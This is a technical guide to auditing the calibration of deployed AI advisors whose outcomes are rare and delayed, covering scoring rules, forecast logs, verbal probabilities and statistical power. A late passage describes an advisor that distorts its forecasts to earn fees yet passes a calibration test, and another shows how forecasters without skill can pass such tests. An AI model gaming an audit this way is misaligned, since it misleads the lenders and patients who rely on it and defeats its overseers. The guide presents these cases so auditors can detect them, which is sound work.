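# Auditing the calibration of deployed AI advisors when outcomes are rare and delayed

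## What calibration is and why rare, late outcomes hide its failure

An advisor is any deployed AI system whose output is a probability that people act on, or can be converted into one. For example, a bank's scoring model might put a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year at 1%, and a hospital's software might put a patient's chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 3%. Calibration is the agreement between an advisor's probabilities and how often the events happen. If the bank's model is calibrated, about one in a hundred of the borrowers it puts at 1% will default within a year.

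Credit scores and clinical risk scores are the familiar kinds of advisor. Language models are a newer kind, and they often give the probability in a sentence. Researchers usually treat "I estimate a 20% chance" as a forecast of 0.2, according to *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026). Other advisors are hybrids. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract features from the notices of Australia's electricity market operator, then used a conventional statistical model to turn those features into the probability of a price spike. Calibration means the same thing for all these advisors because it concerns only the probabilities and the outcomes.

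### One outcome cannot refute one probability

Suppose the bank's model gives a borrower a 1% chance of default and the borrower defaults. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because one in a hundred borrowers with a true risk of 1% will default. The bank would have learned even less if the borrower had repaid. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. An auditor also can't compare the forecast with the borrower's true risk, because nobody observes that risk, only whether the borrower defaulted. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) makes the same point about patients.

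The statistician Philip Dawid doubts that a person has a true individual risk that anyone could observe. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) gives the example of Sam, who wants to know the risk of dying within 12 months. Mortality tables give one frequency for people of Sam's age and sex, another for those who also share Sam's smoking habits, and so on until the group contains only Sam. This is the reference class problem, and Dawid finds no unambiguous solution to it. An outsider can still compare forecasts with outcomes over many cases. Forecasters who believe their own probabilities must expect the average probability to match the proportion of events in the long run. If it does not, the forecasts are discredited as a set, even though nobody can identify which one was wrong.

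A forecaster can pass this test on one group of days and fail it on another. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every evening passes over the full record, and so does one who says 0% or 100% and is always right. Dawid therefore adds stricter versions, in which the average forecast must also match the observed frequency within subsets chosen without looking at the outcomes. If wet and dry days alternate, the first forecaster fails when only every second day is checked, because those days are all wet or all dry. Similarly, a lender that gives every loan a 1% chance of default can be right about the whole portfolio even if 2% of its farm loans default and none of an equal number of shop loans do.

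### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

Unlike the constant 50%, the crystal ball has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event got a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

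The base rate is the overall frequency of an event in a population. In an imaginary set of 1,000 cases, 10 end in the event, so the base rate is 1%. The 500 lower-risk cases account for 1 event and the 500 higher-risk cases account for the other 9. Four imaginary advisors assess these cases.

| Advisor | Probability given to the 500 lower-risk cases | Probability given to the 500 higher-risk cases | Events expected | Events observed | AUROC |
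|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.4% | 3.6% | 20 | 10 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.2% | 1.8% | 10 | 10 | 0.70 |
| D | 2% | 2% | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

Advisor A is calibrated but cannot tell one case from another. Advisor B ranks the cases as well as C does but doubles every risk estimate, an error that no measure based on ranks can detect. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

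Choosing a model by its AUROC can lead to overtreatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on 2 million people. QRISK2 was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.771. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham would select 206.

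Most studies of clinical language models optimise and report discrimination and pay little attention to calibration, according to *CURA* (2026), which proposes a method for improving calibration. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested three general-purpose models, Qwen3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, on scientific evidence. The models separated true from false better than chance, but their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that answering 50% every time scored better. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards repaired much of the calibration but could not improve discrimination, because it does not change the ranking.

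### Measuring the level, the spread and the shape

The simplest summary of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of events that happened divided by the sum of the stated probabilities. A ratio below 1 means the advisor overstates risk, and a ratio above 1 means it understates risk. The ratio is 1 for advisors A and C and 0.5 for B and D.

Two further numbers come from regressing the outcomes on the stated log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)):

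log-odds of the event = a + b × (stated log-odds)

The calibration intercept is the fitted value of a when b is fixed at 1. Its target is 0, and a negative value means that stated risks are too high overall. For advisor D it is −0.70, which is the log-odds of 1% minus the log-odds of 2%. The calibration slope is the fitted value of b when a and b are both estimated, and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, too high for high-risk cases and too low for low-risk ones. A slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. Advisor B has a slope of 0.99, so the spread of its probabilities is about right and only their overall level is wrong. Advisors A and D have no slope because the regression needs variation in the stated probabilities, and an advisor that puts nearly everyone at 1% provides almost none.

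Published validations show how the numbers read in practice:

- On 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX had an excellent AUROC of 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues nonetheless found an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.23 and an intercept of 0.81: the model understated the risk. Its slope, 0.93, was close to target.
- A model for blocked coronary arteries, tested in Innsbruck, had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. It overstated risk in general and was too extreme as well.
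- A score for whether a patient's heart restarts after cardiac arrest had an intercept of +0.71 in *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City*, which means that the odds of recovery were about twice what the score implied. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 1.05.

A reliability diagram shows what such summaries can miss. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the stated one. Points on the diagonal show agreement, points below it show probabilities that were too high, and points above it show probabilities that were too low. *Forecast verification*, a guide written by meteorologists, recommends also showing how many forecasts each bin holds. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts in this way. Rain followed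 7% of the forecasts in the lowest class and only half of those in the highest, which covered 80% to 100%. Van Calster and colleagues warned in 2019 that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a curve near the diagonal, so the diagram is worth plotting even when both look good. It shows little when events are rare, however, because ten events spread over ten bins leave about one per bin. For advisor A, the diagram is a single dot.

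### The Brier score and a doubled risk

Analysts often want one number for the quality of a set of forecasts, and the usual choice is the score that Brier proposed in the same 1950 paper. In its modern form for yes-or-no events (the original is twice as large) it is the average squared gap between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

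Lower is better. The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out as follows. Suppose the advisor uses K distinct probabilities, gives the value pₖ to nₖ cases, and a fraction fₖ of those cases end in the event; f is the base rate. Then

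Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − pₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − f)²

uncertainty = f × (1 − f)

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so it is zero for a calibrated advisor. Siegert shows that it equals how much the score would improve if each stated probability were replaced with the outcome frequency observed among the cases given that probability. The resolution term rewards the advisor for sorting cases into groups with different outcome frequencies. The uncertainty term is the score of a forecaster who assigns the base rate to every case, and the advisor has no influence on it.

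| Advisor | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.009900 | 0.009900 |
| B | 0.000164 | 0.000064 | 0.009900 | 0.010000 |
| C | 0 | 0.000064 | 0.009900 | 0.009836 |
| D | 0.000100 | 0 | 0.009900 | 0.010000 |

The best and worst advisors' scores differ only in the fourth decimal place. Hoessly gives the general rule that a forecast that misses the true probability by e worsens the expected score by e squared, whatever the true probability is. Advisor D gives 2% where the truth is 1%, so its penalty is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. That is about one per cent of the uncertainty term, 0.0099. If the truth were 20% and the forecast 40%, the same doubling would add 0.04 to an uncertainty term of 0.16, an increase of 25 per cent. Chance variation also hides a penalty as small as advisor D's. One additional event among the 1,000 cases raises advisor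 A's score by 0.00098, nearly ten times that penalty.

An advisor that gives every case 0% also scores 0.0100, the same as B and D. Jewson (2004) objects to this behavior in *The problem with the Brier score*. When the true risk is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400, although zero means the event cannot happen and 1 in 400 is a fair attempt at a small number. Jewson would replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, the probability that the forecasts gave to what actually happened. Under the logarithmic version of that score, advisor D's doubling of the risk worsens its score by about 5.6% of the baseline instead of 1%, and a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty the first time the event occurs. The objection relies on intuition about ratios, and the Brier score still ranks the true probability first in expectation. But users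 care about ratios when 1% and 2% lead to different decisions. Changing the score makes the error look larger but does not add to the ten events on record.

A low Brier score is therefore weak evidence of calibration, especially when events are rare. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, measures calibration separately for the related reason that an overconfident forecaster can still score well if it separates the cases well. Comparing Brier scores across periods can also mislead, because the score depends on the base rate. In the electricity study, a spike followed within 24 hours for 14.0% of forecasts in the development data and for 1.56% in the final test. That fall alone shrinks the uncertainty term from 0.120 to 0.015, so a forecaster who knew only the base rate would seem to have improved almost eightfold.

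### Four obstacles

Even with the right measures, four things can keep an auditor from a verdict.

One reason rare outcomes hide poor calibration is that an audit has few events to check. If a home insurer puts the yearly chance of a serious fire at 0.1% for each of 1,000 houses, it should expect one fire a year on average. Seeing none or two would not be surprising, and either could also happen if the true risk were half or twice as large. The number of events an audit needs depends on the statistical power it requires.

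Delay is another problem. If a doctor uses a model in 2026 to tell a patient that their ten-year risk of a heart attack is 8%, the clinic won't have the full outcome until 2036, and it may well have replaced the model by then.

Outcomes can also depend on one another. A hailstorm that dents one car in a street usually dents the rest, so forty insurance claims may amount to one piece of evidence about the weather. Loan defaults in a recession are linked in a similar way. Lin and colleagues had 30,720 forecasts to score at each time horizon, over 64 days and five regions, but that period contained only 5 spikes, on 3 days. They estimated that the language model's reading improved the 24-hour forecasts by 0.37%, with a confidence interval from −9.74% to +1.39%.

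Finally, the advice may change the outcome. If a mechanic warns that a car's brakes are likely to fail and the owner replaces them, the warning looks like a false alarm because the brakes never fail. The effect can also make the advisor look better than it is. If a model gives a patient a poor chance of survival and the doctors withhold treatment for that reason, the patient's death counts in the model's favour. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) warn that prediction models can harm patients through such self-fulfilling prophecies and still show good calibration after deployment.

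## Setting up the audit before outcomes arrive

An auditor should decide how to judge an AI advisor before the outcomes arrive. Suppose a bank's advisor gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 1% chance of defaulting within 12 months. An auditor who already knows which borrowers defaulted can unintentionally bias the result when choosing which defaults count, which loans belong in the sample or how large an error is acceptable. At the start, the auditor therefore needs to set up a log, define what counts as a default, decide how to convert the advisor's answers into probabilities, and fix the groups, the tolerance and the decision rule.

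### The forecast log

The bank writes one log entry per forecast, at the moment the advisor answers, and never edits it. The entry holds:

- the time and the case
- the inputs, exactly as the advisor received them
- the model version and its settings
- the full reply, and the probability in it
- any change that a person made before acting on the forecast

Inputs are hard to reconstruct later. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four language models how likely each of 675 late-stage cancer trials was to run to completion. All the trials had ended, and the prompts described them as the public registry now does. But when a trial stops early, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who had joined. The median stopped trial had enrolled 47% of its planned number, and the median completed trial 102%. Ranking the trials by that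 ratio alone gave an AUROC of 0.755. Ranking them by the planned number, the only enrollment figure known at the start, did no better than chance.

A provider can serve a different model version under the same name, so an audit log that records only the name may miss the change. Fezzi ran the test twice within about a week in October 2026, and by the second run Google was answering requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 3.6 Flash. The AUROC under that name rose from 0.815 to 0.868. Fezzi could report the switch because the log included the version each provider returned with its replies. The first run had also kept only the first 80 characters of each reply, and its software had misread some of the answers.

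If staff can override the advisor, the audit needs a record of both the advisor's original probability and the final one. Under the European Central Bank's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), the banks it supervises test the final default probability, overrides included, and report how many ratings staff changed by judgment. Suppose the advisor gives each of the 1,000 borrowers a 1% chance of default, and loan officers raise 50 of them to 5%. Expected defaults rise from 10 to 12. If 12 borrowers default, the observed-to-expected ratio is 1 for the final probabilities but 1.2 for the advisor's own. Without the original probabilities, the auditor would attribute the officers' correction to the advisor.

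The auditor should also record any exclusions in the log. The ECB has banks exclude ratings that were more than 12 months old when the test year began, but they must still report how many they excluded, the average default probability of those ratings and how many of those customers defaulted. This makes it harder to improve a result by dropping unfavorable cases.

### The event, the window and who decides

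Two people working independently from the same files should agree on whether an event happened. The ECB's rules for counting defaults show how much detail this takes. A customer who defaults twice in the year counts once. A missed payment caused by a computer error does not count. A default still counts if the bank moved the customer to a different model during the year. Customers who leave the bank without defaulting are put in a separate category because some of them are censored, meaning the bank stopped observing them before their outcome was known.

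How an audit defines the outcome can reverse its result. In Fezzi's test set, 24.6% of trials stopped early. Excluding stops attributed to recruitment, administration or the sponsor lowers the rate to 11.9%, and counting only those attributed to a lack of benefit lowers it to 5.9%. Under the first definition, Claude Opus 5.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, much better than the 0.193 of a constant forecast. Under the last, the same forecasts scored 0.089, worse than the constant forecast's 0.057. The models had forecast completion in general, so the first definition is the fair one, but an auditor who chose the definition after seeing the scores could have defended either result.

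The audit window needs a start, an end and a rule about which date counts. Of 136 other trials that the registry first listed as finished in December 2025 or later, 27 had reached their main completion date before 2024. An auditor who used the listing date would put those outcomes in the wrong year. It is safer to use the date of the event, and to wait a fixed period for late reports after the window closes.

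Somebody also has to rule on unclear cases. Nearly a third of the stopped trials in Fezzi's data gave no reason, or gave one that a keyword search could not classify. The person who rules on such cases should not see the forecasts, because knowing about a 1% forecast makes it tempting to attribute a borderline default to a computer error.

### Turning words into a probability

A language model may tell a loan officer that default is "very unlikely", but nobody can compare that phrase with an observed default rate. Converting it to a probability afterwards, using a table of what people usually mean by it, can misrepresent the model's estimate. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains such a table for 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings for each, and puts "very unlikely" near 12%. If the bank's advisor called all 1,000 borrowers "very unlikely"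 to default, the table would imply about 120 defaults. If ten borrowers then defaulted, the advisor would appear to have overstated the risk about twelvefold, although the model may have meant 1%.

No fixed table that assigns probabilities to words can be right for every reader. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies in which people used "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%. People also read the same word as a lower probability when the event is rare and as a higher one when its consequences are severe, and a loan default or a case of sepsis can be both rare and severe.

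Language models interpret probability words differently from people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but mostly gave them higher probabilities. "Possible" averaged about 51%, compared with 37% for people. The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. The most consistent model, GPT-5.5, gave a number that was on average 4.5 percentage points from the original. Llama3-8B was off by 27.7 points, more than if it had answered 50% every time.

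*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how language models put probabilities into words, which matters when a language model explains another model's output. Nine models were given samples from a known distribution and chose one of seven phrases to describe the probability. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same input, and its phrases were within 8 points of expert readings on average. Seven others missed by 24 to 41 points. The lowest probability tested was 5%, so GPT-5.4's result does not show that a phrase can distinguish 1% from 2%.

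An auditor could instead use past outcomes to estimate what probability each phrase represents for a particular model, as a method by Duan and colleagues does. This works only if the auditor fixes the probabilities before the audit period. An auditor who sets "very unlikely" to the frequency observed during the audit will find perfect calibration, whatever the advisor said.

### Asking a language model for a number

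It is better to ask for a number at the time of the forecast, on a fixed answer line that software can read. The scale must be fine enough to express the risk. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models mostly stated their confidence in multiples of 5%. On that scale, the bank's advisor could answer only 0% or 5%, meaning either no expected defaults or 50. Even whole percentages are coarse around 1%, so the auditor might ask for the expected number of defaults per 10,000 similar borrowers, and test the question first to see whether the model uses the finer scale.

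A number in the right format may still carry little information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, when simply asked, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models contain well-calibrated internal information about their own accuracy, but their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Five had worse Brier scores than a guesser who picks one of the four options at random and states 25% confidence. These studies concern a model's confidence in its own answers rather than its forecasts of defaults, but they are reason enough not to take a stated 1% on trust.

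*ConfidenceBench* also scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour models that decline the hardest questions. An auditor of forecasts needs to set a similar rule in advance, such as entering the base rate for each refused forecast and reporting the number of refusals.

Answers also vary between runs. In Fezzi's repeated runs, the forecast for a typical trial had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports an average standard deviation of about 4 points across five runs of a GPT-5.4 forecasting system on 50 questions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was far less stable, with forecasts that jumped between 0% and 100% for 21% of the trials that Fezzi repeated. The spread may be smaller for risks near 1%, but an increase of two points would turn a 1% forecast into 3%.

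Averaging forecasts from several runs improves accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system built from language models, found that the average of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140, against 0.1182 for a single run, with little gain beyond a handful of runs. The median did equally well, at 0.1138, but the mean and median can differ widely for rare events. If nine runs say 1% and one says 100%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10.9%. The auditor should decide how runs will be combined before outcomes arrive, and log every run. If loan officers see only one run, the audit should test single runs, because averaging would test a different system from the one they use.

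Any correction applied to the advisor's forecasts also counts as part of the advisor. The AIA team found that its averaged forecasts were too close to 50%, so it multiplied their log-odds by √3, about 1.73, which improved the Brier score on a broad set of questions. The same correction turns a 1% forecast into 0.035%, so the bank would expect 0.35 defaults among its 1,000 borrowers instead of ten.

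### Groups, tolerance and decision rule

How wrong the advisor may be depends on what people do with its probabilities. Suppose that reviewing a loan by hand costs the bank €100 (C) and prevents a default that would cost €5,000 (L). The review is worth its cost when

p × L > C, that is, when p > C/L = 100/5,000 = 2%

The cost-to-loss ratio, C/L, is €100/€5,000, or 2%. An error in the advisor's estimate matters when the estimate and the true rate are on opposite sides of 2%. The advisor estimates a rate of 1%, so the bank skips the review. If the true rate is 0.5% or 1.8%, skipping is still the right choice and the error costs nothing. If it is 3%, each skipped review loses the bank 3% × €5,000 − €100 = €50 on average, or €50,000 over 1,000 loans.

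| Stated probability | What the bank does | The error matters if the true rate is | Observed-to-expected ratio at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | skips the review | above 2% | 2.00 |
| 1.9% | skips the review | above 2% | 1.05 |
| 4% | reviews the loan | below 2% | 0.50 |

The bank can therefore tolerate an advisor that understates the risk by almost half for borrowers at 1%, but hardly any understatement for those at 1.9%. The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works, and rises to 4% if a review prevents only half of the defaults.

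Other uses leave less room for error. When a bank uses default probabilities to calculate how much capital it must hold, every error changes the result, whether or not it crosses a threshold. The ECB classifies a model's deficiencies as major if they could shift the bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, by 5% or more, and as severe if the shift could be 10% or more. If people use the same probabilities for two purposes, the auditor should set a separate tolerance for each.

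The auditor also names the groups to test, such as farm loans and shop loans, and defines them using only information that was in the log at the time of the forecast. A short list is better because testing twenty groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will produce one false alarm on average even if the advisor is perfectly calibrated.

The decision rule then links each possible result to an action. For borrowers at 1%, the bank might keep the advisor if the confidence interval for the default rate lies below 2%, stop relying on it if the interval lies above 2%, and continue collecting outcomes if the interval includes 2%. With ten expected defaults the interval will be wide, so the third result deserves as much planning as the other two.

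### New versions arrive before the outcomes

Suppose the developer releases a new version every nine months. With a 12-month outcome window, the calendar looks like this:

| Version | Months in use | First forecasts complete their window | Last forecasts complete their window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–9 | month 12 | month 21 |
| 2 | 9–18 | month 21 | month 30 |
| 3 | 18–27 | month 30 | month 39 |

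The bank replaces each version before any of its 12-month windows ends. By the time the record for version 1 is complete, the bank is using version 3.

Early defaults are easy to misread. If the bank makes its 1,000 forecasts evenly over nine months, the average loan is 4.5 months old when version 1 retires. If the advisor is calibrated and the risk is even over the year, about 3.75 of the ten expected defaults will have occurred by then. Dividing 3.75 by ten gives a ratio of 0.38, which wrongly suggests that the advisor overstates risk. The right divisor is 3.75, but only if the risk is even, and new borrowers may rarely default in their first months. Asking the advisor for a three-month probability as well as the 12-month one avoids this assumption, though it leaves fewer defaults to count.

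The bank can also run both versions on the same new borrowers around the changeover. If version 1 gives them an average default probability of 1% and version 2 gives them 2%, the bank knows that day that at least one version is wrong, though it has to wait for outcomes to learn which. Testing version 2 on old cases is faster than waiting for new outcomes, but its training data may include how those cases ended. The bank should not assume that the new version is better, because one of the newest Google models in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues had the worst Brier score.

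The audit plan should therefore state which version each verdict covers. The ECB's default is the model approved at the start of the test year. A bank may instead test the model in use at the end of the year only if supervisors approved a material change during the year and the bank's validation report also uses the new model.

### Passing the test without knowledge

An advisor can pass a calibration test without using any information about individual cases. It can simply predict the base rate for everyone, as advisor A did in the table of four imaginary advisors. If the default rate is steady, last year's figure is enough.

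Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather. They describe forecasting as a game against Nature. A forecaster who never randomises will lose, because Nature can send rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and a dry day whenever it is not. The forecaster can avoid this by picking at random between two neighbouring forecasts.

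For example, suppose it has rained two more times than expected on days with a 40% forecast and two fewer times than expected on days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50% for tomorrow. If it rains, a 40% forecast increases the excess by 0.6, and a 50% forecast reduces the shortfall by 0.5. If it stays dry, a 40% forecast reduces the excess by 0.4, and a 50% forecast increases the shortfall by 0.5. Whether or not it rains, the total error (the excess plus the shortfall) grows by 0.05 on average. It grows even less if the two forecasts are closer together, such as 44% and 45%.

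Foster and Hart (2023) note that this result casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise. For rare, late events, the base rate is the more practical worry. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) proved that the error of such randomised strategies generally shrinks no faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of outcomes. For 1,000 outcomes that is about 0.03, three times the risk the bank wants to check. These strategies also need each outcome before the next forecast, but the bank's advisor waits months for outcomes.

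In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that coherent forecasters, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who update them correctly, expect to be calibrated. The argument that miscalibration discredits a set of forecasts rests on this theorem, which is compatible with Foster and Vohra's 1998 result. A failed calibration test still counts against forecasters, but a passed test is weak evidence of skill because an ignorant forecaster can also pass.

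When outcomes are delayed, poor calibration is weaker evidence against a forecaster. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that coherent forecasters can always expect to be calibrated if they know all earlier outcomes when they make each forecast. Without that feedback, they can expect this only under further conditions. Suppose a forecaster gives a recession an even chance, and expects 1.5% of 1,000 borrowers to default if it comes and 0.5% if it does not. The honest forecast for each borrower is 1%, but the forecaster expects about 15 defaults in a recession and about 5 otherwise, not 10. One bad year is therefore weaker evidence against an advisor than it would be if the 1,000 outcomes were independent.

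Auditors can detect base-rate forecasts by testing calibration within groups they choose themselves and by reporting discrimination alongside calibration. Advisor A expected five events in each half of its 1,000 cases, but one half had one event and the other had nine, giving observed-to-expected ratios of 0.2 and 1.8. The bank's auditor could look for the same pattern by splitting borrowers by whether they have missed payments before. An AUROC of 0.50 also signals a problem, because it means the forecasts rank cases no better than chance.

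A forecaster who randomises can sometimes pass even when calibration is checked within groups. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) recounts proofs that an ignorant forecaster can pass a broader class of calibration tests. It also describes a stronger test by Feinberg and Stewart, which checks each forecaster only on occasions when the other forecasters' probabilities are also fixed. Informed forecasters are sure to pass, while ignorant ones can pass only in a set of circumstances that is small in a technical sense. The bank could apply this idea by running a simple statistical model beside the advisor and testing the advisor separately on cases where the model gives a probability of 0.2% and cases where it gives 1.8%.

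The same check helps when an advisor withholds information. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an informed expert may gain by distorting its forecasts and still pass a calibration test. For example, a provider that earns a fee for every loan the bank approves without a review might know that 550 borrowers have a 1% risk of default and 450 have a 3% risk, but report 1.9% for all of them. About 19 would default, as forecast, but the bank would review none of the 450 loans that were worth reviewing. If the simple model can tell the two kinds of borrower apart, it will have a higher AUROC than the advisor.

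## How many events an audit needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a miscalibration of a given size. An auditor can calculate it before any outcome arrives, using the number of forecasts and the probabilities in them. The calculations here treat cases as independent, so they overstate power when defaults come in clusters.

### A thousand cases at 1%

The bank's advisor gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 1% chance of default. If that is right, the number of defaults, X, follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10:

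P(X = k) = C(1000, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(1000 − k)

Here C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k borrowers out of 1,000. To check whether the advisor understates risk, an auditor sets an alarm at the lowest number of defaults that would be reached no more than 5% of the time if the advisor were calibrated. With a calibrated advisor, 15 or more defaults would occur 8.2% of the time and 16 or more would occur 4.8% of the time, so the auditor sets the alarm at 16. The 5% limit assumes that the auditor checks only once, at the end of the window. Checking every month would produce more false alarms.

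If the true rate is 2%, the bank should expect 20 defaults and has an 85% chance of seeing at least 16. If the true rate is 1.5%, that chance is only 43%, so the audit will probably miss the error. For an advisor that predicts a 0.1% rate, the bank expects one default, and the alarm requires four because three or more would occur 8% of the time even if the advisor were calibrated. If the true rate is twice the predicted rate, the alarm goes off 14% of the time.

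| Cases and stated risk | Events expected | Alarm at | False alarms | Power if true risk is 1.25 times stated | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 0.1% | 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 4% | 7% | 14% |
| 1,000 at 1% | 10 | 16 | 4.8% | 19% | 43% | 85% |
| 10,000 at 0.1% | 10 | 16 | 4.9% | 19% | 43% | 84% |
| 5,000 at 1% | 50 | 63 | 4.2% | 49% | 93% | over 99% |
| 10,000 at 1% | 100 | 118 | 4.2% | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |

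Ten expected events give nearly the same power whether they come from 1,000 cases or 10,000. For rare outcomes, an auditor should therefore first decide how many events the audit needs, then calculate how many cases should produce them.

Overstated risk is harder to detect. If an advisor states a 1% risk of default in each of 1,000 cases, ten defaults are expected, and the audit flags the risk as overstated if four or fewer occur. When the true rate is 0.5%, that happens only 44% of the time. At a stated risk of 0.1%, 1,000 cases are too few for such a test, because even a calibrated advisor would see no defaults 37% of the time.

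The same arithmetic shows how often the bank's decision rule, which compares the 95% confidence interval for the default rate with 2%, will give a clear answer. With 1,000 borrowers and an exact binomial interval, the bank would keep the advisor at 11 defaults or fewer, drop it at 30 or more, and continue collecting outcomes in between. The bank has a 70% chance of keeping a calibrated advisor. If the true default rate is 3%, it has only about a 53% chance of dropping the advisor, and would otherwise almost always continue collecting outcomes.

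### No events so far

Suppose that 1,000 cases at a stated 0.1% have all completed their window and none ended in the event. The auditor can ask how high the true risk p could be before a run of zeros became implausible. Setting the probability of no events in N cases to 5% gives

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

If N independent cases produce no events, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. For 1,000 cases the limit is 0.3%, three times the advisor's estimate of 0.1%. A clean record is weak reassurance because many different risks could produce it. Its probability is 37% if the advisor's estimate is right and 14% if the true risk is double, so it favours the estimate over the doubled risk by a factor of only 2.7.

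Bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without an event. But if the advisor's 0.1% forecasts are calibrated, those cases will include three events on average, and there is only a 5% chance of none. An auditor who requires 3,000 cases without an event will therefore rarely get them, even from a correct advisor.

N should count only cases whose outcome is known. If 400 of the 1,000 loans have completed their 12 months, the limit is 3/400, or 0.75%.

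### Why binned calibration error misleads

Machine-learning papers often summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts forecasts into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average forecast and the event frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − pₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in bin k, fₖ the event frequency and pₖ the average forecast. Because the formula uses absolute values, chance deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a calibrated advisor's 1,000 forecasts vary slightly around 1%, and an auditor sorts them into equal-sized bins. The average ECE from chance alone is then:

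| Bins | Cases per bin | Average ECE of a calibrated advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.25 percentage points |
| 10 | 100 | 0.73 percentage points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8 percentage points |

The advisor's true error is zero throughout. If the true risk were 2% instead, the advisor would be understating every risk by half, and the ten-bin figure would average 1.27 points. A perfect advisor's average is more than half of that.

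Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration they knew, and found it most severe for perfectly calibrated models. The ECE can also be too low, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Its most common version uses 15 bins of equal width, which puts every forecast below 6.7% in the same bin. An advisor that forecast 0.5% for events with a true probability of 1.5%, and 1.5% for events with a true probability of 0.5%, could then have an ECE close to zero.

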